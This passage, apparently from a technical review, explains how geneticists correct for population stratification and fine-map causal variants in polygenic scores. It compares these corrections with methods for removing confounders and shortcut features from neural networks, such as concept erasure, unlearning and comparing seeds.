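K measures how related people i and k are, averaged over m variants, where pⱼ is the frequency of the counted allele. It is positive if two people share more alleles than an average pair, and negative if they share fewer. In the model, related people tend to have similar values of g, so a variant gets less credit for trait differences that follow general relatedness.

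Sotoudeh, Trejo and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying direct genetic signal captured by principal component adjustment*, explain that principal component adjustment and mixed models are closely linked, because the principal components are the main axes of K. In effect, a mixed model adjusts for every component at once but shrinks their slopes towards zero, especially those of the minor components. It also accounts for close relatives in the sample, which adjusting for a few components cannot do.

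K normally includes the variant being tested, so g can absorb part of that variant's effect. Researchers often avoid this by calculating K without the chromosome that carries the variant.

Mixed models assume that people's traits are similar in proportion to their genetic relatedness, K. A cause confined to one town breaks this assumption, because the town's residents may be barely more related to each other than to people in the next town.

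### The LD score regression intercept

LD score regression checks for confounding after a GWAS. Each variant has a test statistic, χ², equal to its squared estimate divided by its squared standard error. It also has an LD score, ℓ, the sum of its squared correlations with other variants. The expected test statistic is:

expected χ²ⱼ = 1 + Na + (Nh²/M)ℓⱼ

N is the number of participants, M the number of variants, h² the heritability those variants account for, and a the amount of confounding. Chance alone gives an average χ² of 1. The last term is the contribution of real effects, which grows with the LD score. The method assumes that confounding adds the same amount to the average χ² at every variant and therefore raises only the intercept, 1 + Na.

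Suppose N is 100,000, M is 1 million, h² is 0.5 and the intercept is 1.2. A variant with an LD score of 20 then has an expected χ² of 2.2, and one with a score of 200 has an expected χ² of 11.2. If the average LD score is 100, the average χ² is 6.2. This average exceeds 1 by 5.2, and confounding accounts for 0.2 of that excess, or about 4%. Geneticists call this share the ratio and report it alongside the intercept.

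As the height scores showed, confounding can be stronger at variants with high LD scores, and the intercept then misses part of it. The ratio can also be small even when the confounding matters, because it describes the average test statistic and doesn't measure whether the small biases all push a polygenic score in the same direction.

### Structure that common variants miss

Researchers usually compute the components and K from common variants, which can reflect recent history poorly. Zaidi and Mathieson showed this in *Demographic history mediates the effect of stratification on polygenic scores* by simulating 9,000 people in a six-by-six grid of local populations that differed genetically about as much as the regions of Britain do. In one version the populations had always been separate, and in the other they had formed only 100 generations ago.

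They then compared components from common variants with components from rare ones, which had two to four copies in the sample. The first 100 common-variant components explained 50% of the variation in the first rare-variant component when the structure was old, but 3% when it was recent. Most common variants are older than the recent structure, so every local population inherited them at similar frequencies, and 100 generations was too short for those frequencies to drift far apart. Rare variants have often arisen more recently, and their copies tend to stay near where they arose.

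Everyone on the grid then received a trait with no genetic cause. When the trait's average value rose smoothly from one end of the grid to the other and the population structure was recent, adjusting for 100 principal components computed from common variants left false associations. Mixed models based on common variants did no better, but adjusting for components computed from rare variants removed the false associations.

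When the trait was higher in just one local population, neither kind of component fully corrected the confounding. A common check for confounding, whether the median test statistic is too high, could not detect it. Only the few variants concentrated in that population were affected, and they hardly change the median.

Polygenic scores had the same weakness. For a trait with 2,000 causal variants, errors in the scores still matched the geographic pattern of the environment after adjustment for 100 components computed from common variants. In a version modelled on England and Wales, adjusting for components computed from rare variants corrected the scores across most of the map but not in Cornwall, which had only 17 of the 9,000 participants.

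The smooth environmental effect in these simulations was two standard deviations from end to end, probably much larger than for most real traits. The simulations are therefore good evidence about which kinds of confounding escape correction, but not about how much of that confounding remains in real scores.

### A lower intercept without clearly better scores

In *Within-sibling attenuation of polygenic risk score accuracy*, Kelly, Onuorah and Gilbert tested the adjustments on real data from the UK Biobank. They built scores for four diseases, and for educational attainment recoded as a yes-or-no trait. Then they formed pairs of siblings and pairs of unrelated people in which only one person had the disease, and counted how often that person had the higher score.

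Without adjustment, the score for coronary artery disease was right for 57.3% of unrelated pairs and 53.8% of sibling pairs. Guessing would be right half the time, so the score's advantage over guessing was 48% smaller for sibling pairs, at 3.8 percentage points instead of 7.3.

| Trait | No adjustment | 16 components | 16 components and mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease | 48% | 36% | 36% |
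| Type 2 diabetes | 34% | 23% | 25% |
| Breast cancer | 40% | 32% | 15% |
| Prostate cancer | −24% | −6% | −22% |
| Educational attainment | 64% | 60% | 61% |

These percentages are not comparable with the earlier ones, which were based on slopes. Siblings' scores differ less than those of unrelated people, which makes it harder to tell from the scores which sibling has the disease. A rough calculation suggests that a score with no confounding would lose about 29% of its advantage for this reason alone. The adjusted figures for heart disease and diabetes are close to that, but the figure for education is about twice that.

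Adding components lowered the LD score regression intercept for most traits, with the largest drop for education. But the amount of accuracy that the education score lost among siblings hardly changed. Across all traits, Kelly and colleagues found no significant difference in this loss between adjustment methods (p = 0.996).

That isn't strong evidence that the components have no effect. The heart-disease estimates come from about 3,800 pairs of each kind and have standard errors of roughly 12 points, so the test could easily miss a modest improvement. The prostate-cancer estimates come from only 147 pairs of brothers, too few to conclude much from the negative figures.

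Parents' influence on their children and assortative mating both cause attenuation, and adjusting for components is not expected to remove either, so the high figure for education is also not proof of leftover stratification. The study does show that the intercept can fall a lot with almost no change in how well a score distinguishes siblings. Someone who looked only at the intercept would have overestimated the improvement.

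### Real effects that go with ancestry

Adjusting for ancestry can also remove real effects. Lawson, Davies and colleagues (2019), in *Is population structure in the genetic biobank era irrelevant*, give the example of an allele that raises the risk of skin cancer by making skin lighter. Skin tone varies with ancestry, so the ancestry components account for part of the allele's effect, and the adjusted estimate is too small.

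They also simulated people descended from a mixture of two older populations. If the populations differed genetically in the trait, adjusting for components made predictions worse. If the difference was purely environmental, the unadjusted score seemed to predict well, but only in new samples with the same confounding. A researcher cannot tell from the genetic data alone which of these situations applies.

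Family data can help, because a child's position on a component differs from the average of the parents' positions only by chance. Sotoudeh and colleagues used this to measure how much direct genetic effect the components contain. They studied nine traits in 38,738 white British participants in the UK Biobank who had a parent or sibling in the data, and inferred missing parents' alleles from their children's. In simplified form, the regression was:

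y = μ + Σγᵥūᵥ + Σδᵥuᵥ + e

Here ūᵥ is the average of the parents' positions on component v, and uᵥ is the child's position. The slope δᵥ on the child's position measures direct effects, as in a family GWAS.

Together, the 40 components had significant direct effects on all nine traits. For most components, the slopes within families were similar to those among unrelated people, but there were exceptions among the leading components. For example, the first component predicted body mass index and birthweight among unrelated people but not within families, as one would expect if it were confounded.

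The effects were small, however. Adding all 40 components to a family-based model that already contained a polygenic score did not significantly change the score's estimated effect for any trait. Within-family GWAS also gave nearly identical results with and without the components.

Adjusting for structure seems to lose little real signal among people of similar ancestry. It could lose more in a more varied sample, where more of the genetic differences in a trait lie along the leading principal components. The test with finished scores is also limited because the GWAS behind them had already included some correction for structure, so any real signal lost at that stage was missing from both versions of the model.

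### Protecting one comparison

Sometimes a researcher needs only one comparison to be free of bias, such as whether average scores differ between north and south in a new sample. Blanc and Berg worked out what has to be adjusted in that case. For each variant j, let rⱼ be how strongly the allele count changes from south to north in the new sample. The test then uses:

q = Σⱼ β̂ⱼrⱼ

Now suppose GWAS participant i has a non-genetic contribution cᵢ to the trait. If xᵢⱼ is the participant's allele count minus the average, and sⱼ is the sum of xᵢⱼ² over all participants, an unadjusted regression adds this error to the variant's weight:

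error in β̂ⱼ = Σᵢ cᵢxᵢⱼ / sⱼ

Putting this into q and adding up over variants first gives:

error in q = Σᵢ cᵢFᵢ, where Fᵢ = Σⱼ rⱼxᵢⱼ / sⱼ

F is a single number for each GWAS participant, here measuring how northern that person's genome looks. Confounding biases the test only to the extent that c is correlated with F, however complicated the confounding is. Adding F to the GWAS as a covariate removes that correlation, so the test is unbiased even if nobody has measured c.

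In practice, researchers have to estimate F from the two sets of genotypes. Blanc and Berg tried this on simulated populations in another six-by-six grid. When the environment varied along the grid's diagonal, adjusting for the north–south axis prevented bias in a north–south test but not in an east–west test. Adjusting for ten ordinary components prevented bias in both. When only one local population had an unusual environment, adjusting for the estimated F prevented bias in a comparison between that population and the rest, but adjusting for the ten components did not.

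Even 35 components, enough in theory to describe a grid of 36 populations, did not reliably remove the bias in the single-population case. The later components were mostly noise because each reflected so little genetic variation. F is easier to estimate when the researcher knows which groups to compare. But if the GWAS and the new sample share little population structure, F is estimated poorly and ordinary components can work better.

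In the diagonal case, the ten components described the environment badly, but they still protected the north–south test because it only required them to capture north–south ancestry well. A correction can therefore be adequate for one use of a score but not for another.

### Estimating a hidden confounder with a neural network

Some researchers have carried these methods over to neural networks directly. Tran and Blei (2017), in *Implicit Causal Models for Genome-Wide Association Studies*, point out that both principal components and mixed models work in two stages: estimate a hidden confounder from the genotypes, then estimate the variants' effects given that confounder. They combined the stages in one model:

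allele count for variant j = G(z, wⱼ, noise)

trait = H(all allele counts, z, noise)

Here z is a person's unknown ancestry and wⱼ describes variant j. Neural networks can represent G and H, so the effect of ancestry no longer has to be linear. In simulations with 100,000 variants, the model was 15 to 45 percentage points more accurate than existing methods at identifying causal variants.

Tran and Blei also proved that the estimates approach the truth with enough data, if the diagram of causes is correct and the model can represent the true process. Roughly, each additional variant gives more information about z. Blei and Yixin Wang later extended this reasoning to other problems with many possible causes, in a method they called the deconfounder.

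Alexander D'Amour responded with counterexamples in which many causes are not enough. A small version has three measured features, each equal to a hidden factor z plus its own noise, where every term follows a bell curve with a variance of 1. Consider two explanations of an outcome:

outcome = z + noise with variance 1

outcome = 0.25 × (sum of the three features) + noise with variance 1.25

The features have no effect in the first case, and z has no effect of its own in the second. But because the best guess of z from the features is a quarter of their sum, both cases produce exactly the same distribution of features and outcomes, and no amount of data on these variables can distinguish them.

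With many more features, z becomes easier to estimate but can be harder to separate from the features. If the features determine z completely, no two cases have the same features and a different z, so separating the effect of z from the effects of the features depends on assumptions about the form of the model. Such assumptions are often plausible in genetic studies, because each variant has a tiny effect and contributes very little to the estimate of ancestry. They are harder to justify for a network, where a few features may account for most of the output.

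Haohan Wang, co-author of the review *Deep Learning for Genomics* (Yue and Wang, 2018), and Eric Xing had worked on mixed models for GWAS. With Zhenglin Wu, they proposed a more direct correction for networks in *Removing Confounding Factors Associated Weights in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). It first trains a network in the normal way. It then uses labels for the confounder, such as the hospital, to find which weights in the final part of the network respond to it, and sets those weights to zero:

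φ′ = φ ⊗ M

φ is the list of weights, M is a matching list of ones and zeros, and ⊗ means multiplying them item by item. *Mitigating Confounding in Speech-Based Dementia Detection through Weight Masking* (2025) extends the method to language models that look for signs of dementia in transcripts of patients' speech, with the speaker's gender as the confounder.

This approach is weak when one weight serves two purposes. A weight on cloudy patches in the lung may respond to the hospital label because one hospital has sicker patients. Setting it to zero would then remove some of the information used for diagnosis.

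### Removing a direction from a network's features

Other methods change the features instead. Adversarial training adds a second network that tries to guess the hospital from the first network's features. The first network then trains to minimise:

loss = diagnosis error − λ × hospital-guessing error

A larger λ puts more weight on removing information about the hospital from the features. If training works, the features become less informative about the hospital while remaining useful for diagnosis. But when the second network fails to predict the hospital, it may just have been too small or poorly trained, and a better one might still be able to do it from the same features.

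A simpler option is to leave the network as it is and delete one direction from its activations. If v is a direction of length 1 that indicates the hospital, the new activations are:

a′ = a − (a · v)v

For example, if a is (2, 1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), then a · v is 2 and a′ is (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along v.

Deleting one direction from a network's activations is often not enough to remove a concept. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) describes a method that trains a linear classifier to predict the unwanted concept, deletes the direction the classifier used, and repeats until no linear classifier succeeds. A later method, LEACE, needs only one calculation, which makes the average activations equal in every group while changing the activations as little as possible.

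Such erasure can work very well. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) tested it on computer representations of Swiss court summaries in several languages. The task was to match summaries of the same case, but the representations also grouped documents by language. Erasing the language information improved matching for every model tested, except in one instance where the matching was already perfect.

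Language is a convenient target because each document's language is known and has no bearing on which case it describes. Geneticists don't need group labels to find principal components, but applying the same procedure to a network would be risky. The leading components of a genotype matrix mostly reflect ancestry, and any one trait has only a small influence on them. In a trained network, the leading components of the activations may instead reflect the distinctions it learned to make, such as between tumour and normal tissue, and removing them could ruin the network.

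Developers who use labels to remove group information face the same problem as in the grid simulations, because labels can miss differences within a group. A hospital label won't show that one department replaced its scanner last month, just as broad ancestry components miss a single unusual town.

Blanc and Berg's approach would help with a known comparison, but it doesn't transfer neatly to networks either. A GWAS fits each variant separately, so it can include F as an extra covariate, but a network's last layer usually fits all its features together. If developers calculated F from those features, it would be a weighted sum of them, and the regression could not separate its effect from theirs. Developers would need to measure F another way, perhaps from scanner records or a different network.

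### Useful signal lost with the group

Erasing an unwanted direction removes more useful information the more that direction overlaps with the useful one. If the activations vary equally in all directions and the cosine of the angle between the two directions is 0.6, erasing the unwanted one removes 0.6² = 36% of the variance along the useful one. If the directions are at right angles, it removes none.

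When groups differ in how often an outcome occurs, information about the outcome is also information about the group. In the pneumonia study, about 34% of scans from one hospital system showed the disease, against 1% from the other. If a network had a feature that perfectly indicated pneumonia and did not otherwise depend on the hospital, and each system supplied the same number of scans, about 97% of the scans with pneumonia would come from the first system. The feature would therefore carry information about the hospital, and a method that removed all such information would have to damage the diagnosis.

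Developers can avoid this by balancing disease rates before they measure or remove the hospital information. Geneticists can't arrange their samples so easily, but thousands of variants contribute to a typical trait, so adjusting for 40 components leaves most of the trait's genetic variation intact. A network may represent its diagnosis along only a few directions, so deleting one can remove far more of the information it uses for the diagnosis.

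Recent methods try to reduce this loss of accuracy. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) separates the representation of the task from that of the unwanted concept before erasing anything. The separation improved accuracy in the group where the classifier did worst, for every erasure method tested and on all four datasets. This suggests that much of the usual loss is avoidable, at least when labels for both the task and the concept are available.

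To test whether the concept was gone, the study used a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations. This test is common, but it can miss information that remains. Suppose one activation is +1 for half of hospital A's scans and −1 for the other half, and 0 for every scan from hospital B. Its average is zero at both hospitals, so a standard linear probe can't use it to tell them apart, even though squaring it would identify the hospital every time.

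Linearly erasing a concept from an early or middle layer may not stop the network from using it, because later layers can compute nonlinear functions such as squares. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) notes that nonlinear classifiers can still recover concepts after linear erasure, and that removing them completely remained largely an open problem. More flexible erasure also risks destroying more of the other information in the layer.

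In *MANCE*, Avitan (2026) tries to limit this damage by keeping the altered activations close to ones that natural inputs produce. The best version of the method achieved state-of-the-art results on nonlinear erasure. But erasure can be tested only with particular classifiers, and one that nobody has tried might still recover the group information.

### Unlearning a misleading association

Developers can also keep the information but train the network not to misuse it. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied this to models that answer questions about images. These models sometimes report an object that isn't there because it usually appears against the same background.

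The researchers made two sets of images for each object. The "retain" set showed the object without its usual background, and the "forget" set showed the background without the object. Training then minimised:

loss = retain loss + λ × forget loss

The first term rewards the model for recognising the object when it is present, and the second penalises it for answering "yes" when only the background is there. This is closer to editing an association than erasing a concept, since the model can still recognise a beach.

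Before unlearning, the model wrongly reported the missing object in 56% to 65% of test images that contained only the background cues. Afterwards, it did so in 12% to 23%. The test images were made in much the same way as the forget sets, so the improvement would probably be smaller on less similar images.

On a separate test of whether objects were present, one model found 54.5% of the objects before unlearning and 96.2% afterwards, so it had not passed the earlier test by saying "no" to everything. Of 4,000 answers compared on the object test, unlearning corrected 940 and made 12 right answers wrong. The association was much weaker but far from removed, because false reports still occurred in at least one image in eight.

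### Cues that remain after a correction

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, studied where in a network a correction has to act. They found that image classifiers keep using cues that are removed inside the network after it has already processed them. This is the kind of removal their subtitle refers to when it describes classifiers using cues "after they are removed".

They ran each image through the network twice, once with a cue such as a water background and once without it. At a chosen layer, they took the activations at the cue's location from the second run and put them into the first. They measured how much of the cue's influence this undid:

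share undone = (original score − score after replacement) / (original score − score without the cue)

Suppose the score for "waterbird" is 5 with the water and 2 without it. If replacing the activations in an early layer lowers the score to 2.3, the replacement undoes 90% of the water's effect. If replacing them in a late layer lowers the score only to 4.7, it undoes 10%.

In 86% to 93% of the pairs, the replacement had little effect beyond a certain layer, typically around 60% of the way through the network. By then, information about the cue had spread to other locations. Wang and Lu say the cue's influence can still be reversed at that point, but no longer by making changes at its original location. The finding doesn't rule out late concept erasure, which can act on activations from every location at once.

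They also compared several corrections on two sets of artificial photographs. Waterbirds shows birds pasted onto land or water, and UrbanCars shows cars with misleading backgrounds and nearby objects. A leftover influence of 0 means that the prediction matches the one for an image without the cue.

| Correction | Waterbirds: accuracy in worst group | Waterbirds: leftover influence | UrbanCars: accuracy in worst group | UrbanCars: leftover influence |
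|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8% | 0.89 | 47.7% | 0.92 |
| Retrain the last layer on balanced data | 89.8% | 0.61 | 66.2% | 0.68 |
| Replace the cue's activations at one fixed layer | 91.4% | 0.27 | 73.9% | 0.30 |
| Replace them at a layer chosen for each image | 93.8% | 0.14 | 77.3% | 0.17 |

Retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 14 points, close to the best result, but the background still had most of its original influence on the predictions. As with the LD score regression intercept, one measure improved a lot while another improved much less.

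The comparison somewhat favours the last two methods, because their training explicitly rewarded predictions that matched those for images without the cue. They also need an outline of the cue in every image. One can outline a lake behind a bird or a token on an X-ray, but not the faint traces that a camera or scanner leaves across the whole picture.

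## Choosing among correlated features that predict equally well

Adjusting for ancestry and erasing hospital information both target differences between groups, so neither helps with a proxy whose correlation with a real cause makes it predict well in every group in the training data. Neighbouring variants on a chromosome are often so strongly correlated that a score could use any of them and predict about equally well in the GWAS population. The choice matters only when someone uses the score in a population where those correlations are weaker.

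### A thousand scores for eye pressure

D'Amour and colleagues measured how much the choice matters for a score that predicts fluid pressure inside the eye. They ran a GWAS in the UK Biobank, found 4,054 associated variants, and sorted them into 129 clusters of correlated variants. Geneticists usually keep the variant with the strongest association from each cluster. The researchers built one score that way and another 999 by picking a variant at random from each cluster. They fitted the weights for all 1,000 scores on the same 82,309 British participants, with age, sex and body mass index as covariates.

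On 9,662 other British participants, the scores were almost equally accurate, with the standard choice of variants slightly ahead. On 14,898 participants whose principal components placed them outside the British group, their accuracy varied far more, and the standard choice did no better than the rest. The rank correlation between the scores' accuracy in the two groups was only 0.135.

That figure is low partly because the scores were nearly tied on the British data, so their order there was mostly noise. But a researcher who has only British data is in the same position and can't tell from nearly tied scores which one will work elsewhere. The experiment doesn't show whether the scores that did well outside the British group contained more causal variants. The "non-British" group was also a mixture of ancestries, so a score with good average accuracy could still have been poor in some of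 them.

### Underspecification

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors that perform about equally well on held-out data. These predictors may still behave very differently on other data. A simple case is forecasting an epidemic from its first few weeks, when the number of infections grows at a rate of:

growth rate = β − 1/D

Here β is the number of people an infected person infects per day while almost nobody is immune, and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. The growth rate is 0.2 per day if β is 0.3 and D is 10, and also if β is 0.7 and D is 2. The two versions fit the early data equally well, but in the standard model about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 5% in the second.

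Confounding is a different problem from underspecification. In the earlier diet example, the allele improved predictions in the training population, so the best score for that population had to use it unless the researchers knew where people lived. Under underspecification, a predictor that uses the right features can do as well on the training data as one that uses the wrong ones, but the training data gives no reason to prefer it. Switching to the right features therefore need not reduce accuracy in the original population.

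Retraining can help tell the two problems apart. If several networks trained in the same way fail similarly on new data, confounding is more likely than if each fails differently. Similar failures are weaker evidence than different ones, though, because a few training runs reach only some of the possible solutions. In the stars-and-moons example, the network might rely on position in every run even though shape would have fitted the training images equally well.

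The researchers tried this with BERT, a language model. They trained it five times from different random seeds, which set the starting weights, among other things. They then trained 20 networks from each of the five versions to judge how similar two sentences are. The 100 networks were about equally good at this, and the correlations between their judgments and human ratings ranged from 0.87 to 0.90.

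The next test checked for a shortcut based on gender. It compared how similar a network rated "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking", and did the same for other occupations. The difference between the two ratings correlated with the actual share of women in each occupation, at 0.3 to 0.7 depending on the network. The strength of this correlation was only weakly related to performance on the ordinary test (a rank correlation of 0.21, with an interval that reached zero). The seed therefore affected how strongly a network reflected the stereotype, but every run reflected it to some extent, so the training data or procedure probably favoured it somewhat.

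### How fine-mapping works

Geneticists use fine-mapping to work out which of several correlated variants are likely to be causal. Choosing the variant with the strongest association is unreliable. *Towards improved fine-mapping of candidate causal variants* (Li and Zhou, 2025) gives an example with five neighbouring variants. Variants 3 and 5 are causal, but variant 4 is correlated with both and has the strongest association. A common alternative is to select the strongest variant, adjust for it, and look for the next strongest. Here, that procedure selects variants 4 and 5 and misses variant 3.

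Fine-mapping instead compares the possible explanations together. The analysis usually starts with a region of about a million DNA letters around a strong association. Its model includes every variant in the region at once and assumes that most have no effect. If exactly one is causal, the probability that it is variant j is:

probability of j = πⱼBⱼ / (π₁B₁ + π₂B₂ + … + πₘBₘ)

The prior πⱼ is the probability that variant j is causal, before looking at the trait data, and Bⱼ measures how well the data fit if variant j is the causal one. When the candidates have similar standard errors, Bⱼ is roughly proportional to exp(zⱼ²/2), where zⱼ is the variant's estimated effect divided by its standard error. Methods that allow several causal variants apply the same reasoning to combinations of variants.

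The result is a posterior probability for each variant, which researchers use to build a credible set. In the simplest case, they add variants, starting with the most probable, until the total reaches a target such as 95%. If the probabilities are 0.60, 0.25, 0.12, 0.02 and 0.01, the first three variants form the set (total 0.97). Newer methods produce a separate set for each causal variant they detect. In Li and Zhou's example, one set contains variants 3 and 4 and the other contains variant 5. Variant 4 still has a higher probability than variant 3 (0.5 against 0.4), so anyone who kept only the top variant from each set would make the same mistake as before.

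A larger GWAS helps to separate variants that are imperfectly correlated. But as Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Genome-wide fine-mapping improves identification of causal variants*, two perfectly correlated variants will each have a 0.5 probability of being the causal one at any sample size. Telling them apart requires a different kind of information.

### Breaking a tie

Biology can help distinguish between correlated variants. A variant is more likely to matter if it changes a protein, lies in a stretch of DNA that controls a gene, or occupies a position that has stayed the same across many species. Researchers can estimate from the whole genome how much each property matters and adjust the variants' priors accordingly. If one of two perfectly correlated variants has a prior nine times as large as the other's, their posterior probabilities are 90% and 10%.

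Wu and colleagues applied this to a region near the FTO gene that is associated with body mass index. Earlier experiments had shown that one variant there affects how fat cells produce heat. Two methods without biological information selected a different variant, the one with the strongest GWAS association. The method with biological priors gave the experimentally supported variant a probability above 0.9, largely because its position is conserved in other primates. The result is encouraging, though Wu and colleagues chose this example to illustrate their method. Such priors could mislead when a causal variant lies in DNA whose function nobody has recognised.

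The other source is a population with different linkage disequilibrium. Suppose variant A affects a trait and variant B does not, but the two are perfectly correlated in the first population. Suppose also that each standard deviation increase in A's allele count raises the trait by 0.03 standard deviations. A GWAS of 100,000 people would give both variants a z-score of about 0.03 × √100,000 = 9.5.

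In a second population, A has the same effect but its correlation with B is only 0.5. A GWAS of 10,000 people there would give an average z-score of 3 for A and 1.5 for B. At those values, the new data favour A over B by a factor of exp[(3² − 1.5²)/2], or about 29.

| | Variant A (causal) | Variant B |
|---|---|---|
| z in the first population | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Probability after the first GWAS | 50% | 50% |
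| z in the second population | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Probability after both | 97% | 3% |

A z of 3 is far too weak to pass the usual GWAS threshold, but the first study already showed that something in the region matters. The second only has to distinguish between two candidates, so it can be a tenth of the size. Choosing correctly is important because a score that used B would keep only a quarter of the pair's predictive power in the second population (0.5² = 0.25).

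The calculation assumes that the same variant matters in both populations. Brandes and colleagues note that combining ancestries won't identify an effect that exists in only one of them. Hu and colleagues found similar effects in people of African and European ancestry for 47 of the 53 traits they studied, so this seems to be a limited problem for common variants.

### How far to trust the probabilities

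The probabilities depend on the model's assumptions. In simulations for the 2026 version of *Genome-wide fine-mapping improves identification of causal variants*, two widely used methods that analyse one region at a time overestimated how often their high-probability variants were causal. The researchers' preferred method, SBayesRC, analyses the whole genome together and gave more accurate probabilities. In the simplest simulation, 98% of the variants it gave a probability above 0.9 were causal.

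Even a well-calibrated method may give different answers in different samples. In the simulations from 2024, only about a third of the variants that passed 0.9 in one sample of 100,000 people passed it again in a second sample of the same size. The share rose to 71% when the second sample was twice as large.

Fine-mapping has also not yet identified the variants responsible for most of the signal in a typical score. Across 48 real traits, its credible sets accounted for an average of 18% of the heritability that common variants explain. Wu and colleagues predict that reaching 50% would take about 2 million participants on average.

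Li and Zhou caution that a high probability does not establish a biological mechanism. Confounding that the GWAS failed to remove can still affect this probability, so fine-mapping does not replace the adjustments and family comparisons described earlier.

### Whether fine-mapped scores port better

If fine-mapping finds causal variants, the variants with higher probabilities of being causal should keep more of their predictive accuracy in other populations. Wu and colleagues found this pattern when they tested variants from a European-ancestry GWAS in people of African, East Asian and South Asian ancestry.

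The gains for complete scores have been moderate. *Leveraging functional genomic annotations and genome coverage to improve polygenic prediction* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced SBayesRC, which used 7 million variants and 96 kinds of biological information. The paper compared it with a similar method that used about 1 million variants and no biological information. Both sets of scores came from people of European ancestry.

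| Ancestry of the people tested | Average gain in R² |
|---|---|
| European | 14% |
| South Asian | 16% |
| East Asian | 23% |
| African | 34% |

Better estimates of the effects would raise accuracy in every group, so portability improves only where the gain exceeds the 14% seen within Europe. Dividing 1.34 by 1.14 suggests that the share of accuracy retained in people of African ancestry rose by about 17%. A score that previously kept 24% of its European accuracy would now keep about 28%. This calculation is rough, partly because the European figure covers a different set of traits.

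The two additions also worked much better together than separately. In people of European ancestry, extra variants alone raised accuracy by 2.8% and biological information alone by 3.2%, but the combination raised it by 14.2%. Zheng and colleagues explain that biological information describes the causal variant, so it is of limited use when the shorter list contains only a proxy, which may have quite different properties.

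Rakowski and Lippert (2026), in *Multiple instance fine-mapping*, trained a neural network to choose variants from the 512 DNA letters around each one. They had no list of confirmed causal variants to train it on, so they used blocks of correlated variants from more than 13,000 GWAS and assumed that each block contained at least one. The network gave every variant a score, and the block's score was the highest among them:

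block score = max(score of variant 1, …, score of variant m)

Training raised this maximum for blocks with GWAS associations and lowered the scores of unassociated variants. The network could therefore learn which DNA patterns the associated blocks had in common without labels showing which variant in a block was responsible.

The researchers then built scores for 20 traits from European-ancestry GWAS results, using the network's top variant in each block, and tested them in five other ancestry groups. The average R² was 0.042, compared with 0.040 for the best of 12 other ways of choosing variants. Across all comparisons, the network's choice was significantly better in 15%, significantly worse in 3%, and not clearly different in the other 82%. When the researchers used five variants from each block instead of one, two conventional fine-mapping methods did slightly better than the network.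 Spreading the weight over several candidates seems sensible when the top one is often wrong.

Fine-mapping can recover only the accuracy a score loses by using proxies for causal variants. Alemu and colleagues attribute 82% of the loss in people of African ancestry to linkage disequilibrium and allele frequencies, but only 34% in those of East Asian ancestry and 25% in those of South Asian ancestry. Choosing better variants can't correct the part due to allele frequencies, so the possible gain is smaller than these percentages. The larger share in people of African ancestry fits Zheng and colleagues' results, in which that group benefited most.

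### Comparing networks trained from different seeds

A study of neural networks trained on genetic data shows how some of this could carry over. Yelmen, Alver and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting artificial neural networks to detect genome-wide association signals for complex traits*, trained ten networks to predict schizophrenia from 290,522 variants. The networks differed only in their seeds. For each network, the researchers estimated how strongly each variant influenced the output, and then combined the results:

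adjusted importance = average importance × share of networks in which the variant ranks near the top

A variant that mattered a lot in one network and hardly at all in the others would therefore get a low value. But different networks often picked different variants from the same correlated group, which would make a real signal look unstable. Yelmen and colleagues treated such variants as one signal if their squared correlation was above 0.5. The resulting groups are a little like credible sets, but without probabilities. The grouping was possible because variant number 1,000 is the same variant in all ten networks, whereas the thousandth internal feature could be something unrelated in each of ten image networks.

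Networks do have the same kinds of output, so researchers can compare those instead. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds, and 30 copies of a larger classifier with different seeds in the last stage of training. They tested both groups on ImageNet photographs like those in the training data, and on ObjectNet, which shows many of the same kinds of object in unusual positions and settings. Each figure below is the share of images on which two networks gave different answers, counting only objects of kinds found in both collections.

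| | ImageNet | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller classifier | 24.5% | 50.9% |
| Larger classifier | 9.4% | 25.3% |

Disagreement between the networks more than doubled on ObjectNet's unusual photographs. Some of this increase would occur even if the networks used no shortcuts, because the smaller classifiers were right on only 26% of these images, and two networks that are both wrong can choose different labels. But the networks' accuracies differed by more than random errors would explain, so some had learned rules that worked better in the new settings.

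Developers can also train networks to disagree on purpose, using new inputs that have no labels yet:

loss = error of network 1 + error of network 2 − λ × disagreement on new inputs

Both networks have to fit the training data, but the last term rewards them for fitting it in different ways. With cow photographs, one might use the animal's shape and the other the grass. Their predictions would then differ for cows on beaches, and a few labelled beach photographs would show which network to keep. Similarly, in the example with variants A and B, a small amount of data from the second population was enough because the candidates differ there.

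The inputs on which the networks disagree are worth labelling, but the disagreement doesn't show which feature is responsible, and every network in the group may rely on the same shortcut. Averaging the networks isn't reliable either. When D'Amour and colleagues tested their smaller classifiers on heavily pixelated images, the average of all 50 never beat the best single network.

### Intervening on a network's features

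Researchers can test which feature a network relies on by changing a feature inside the network and seeing whether the output changes. Editing an input also tests what the network uses, whereas fine-mapping is a search for causes of the trait itself.

Correlated features make it hard to interpret experiments that delete features from a network. Suppose a network's confidence that a photograph shows a cow equals the strength of a shape feature or a grass feature, whichever is larger, and both strengths are 1 for a cow in a field. Deleting either feature alone leaves the confidence at 1, so someone testing one feature at a time might conclude that neither matters. Deleting both lowers the confidence to 0. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, because 20 features have more than a million combinations.

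Something similar happened when D'Amour and colleagues trained networks to predict sudden kidney damage from hospital records. The condition was about equally common at all hours. But among patients given a blood test for kidney function, the rate was 8.8% between noon and 6 pm and 5.4% between 6 am and noon, because routine tests were more common in the morning. The time of day was therefore a useful proxy for whether a doctor suspected a problem.

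When the researchers removed the time from the records and trained a new network, it did as well as the others. It had still picked up the time indirectly, and its internal activations predicted the time of day with 85% accuracy. Deleting a named input therefore doesn't show that a network has stopped using the information.

In another test, the researchers altered the recorded time and the mix of blood tests, then compared two networks that differed only in their seeds. Changing morning records to afternoon ones eliminated 1,616 of one network's warnings and 1,694 of the other's, but only 700 of these were the same. A list of the cases in which one network depends on a cue may therefore be a poor predictor of the cases in which the next version will.

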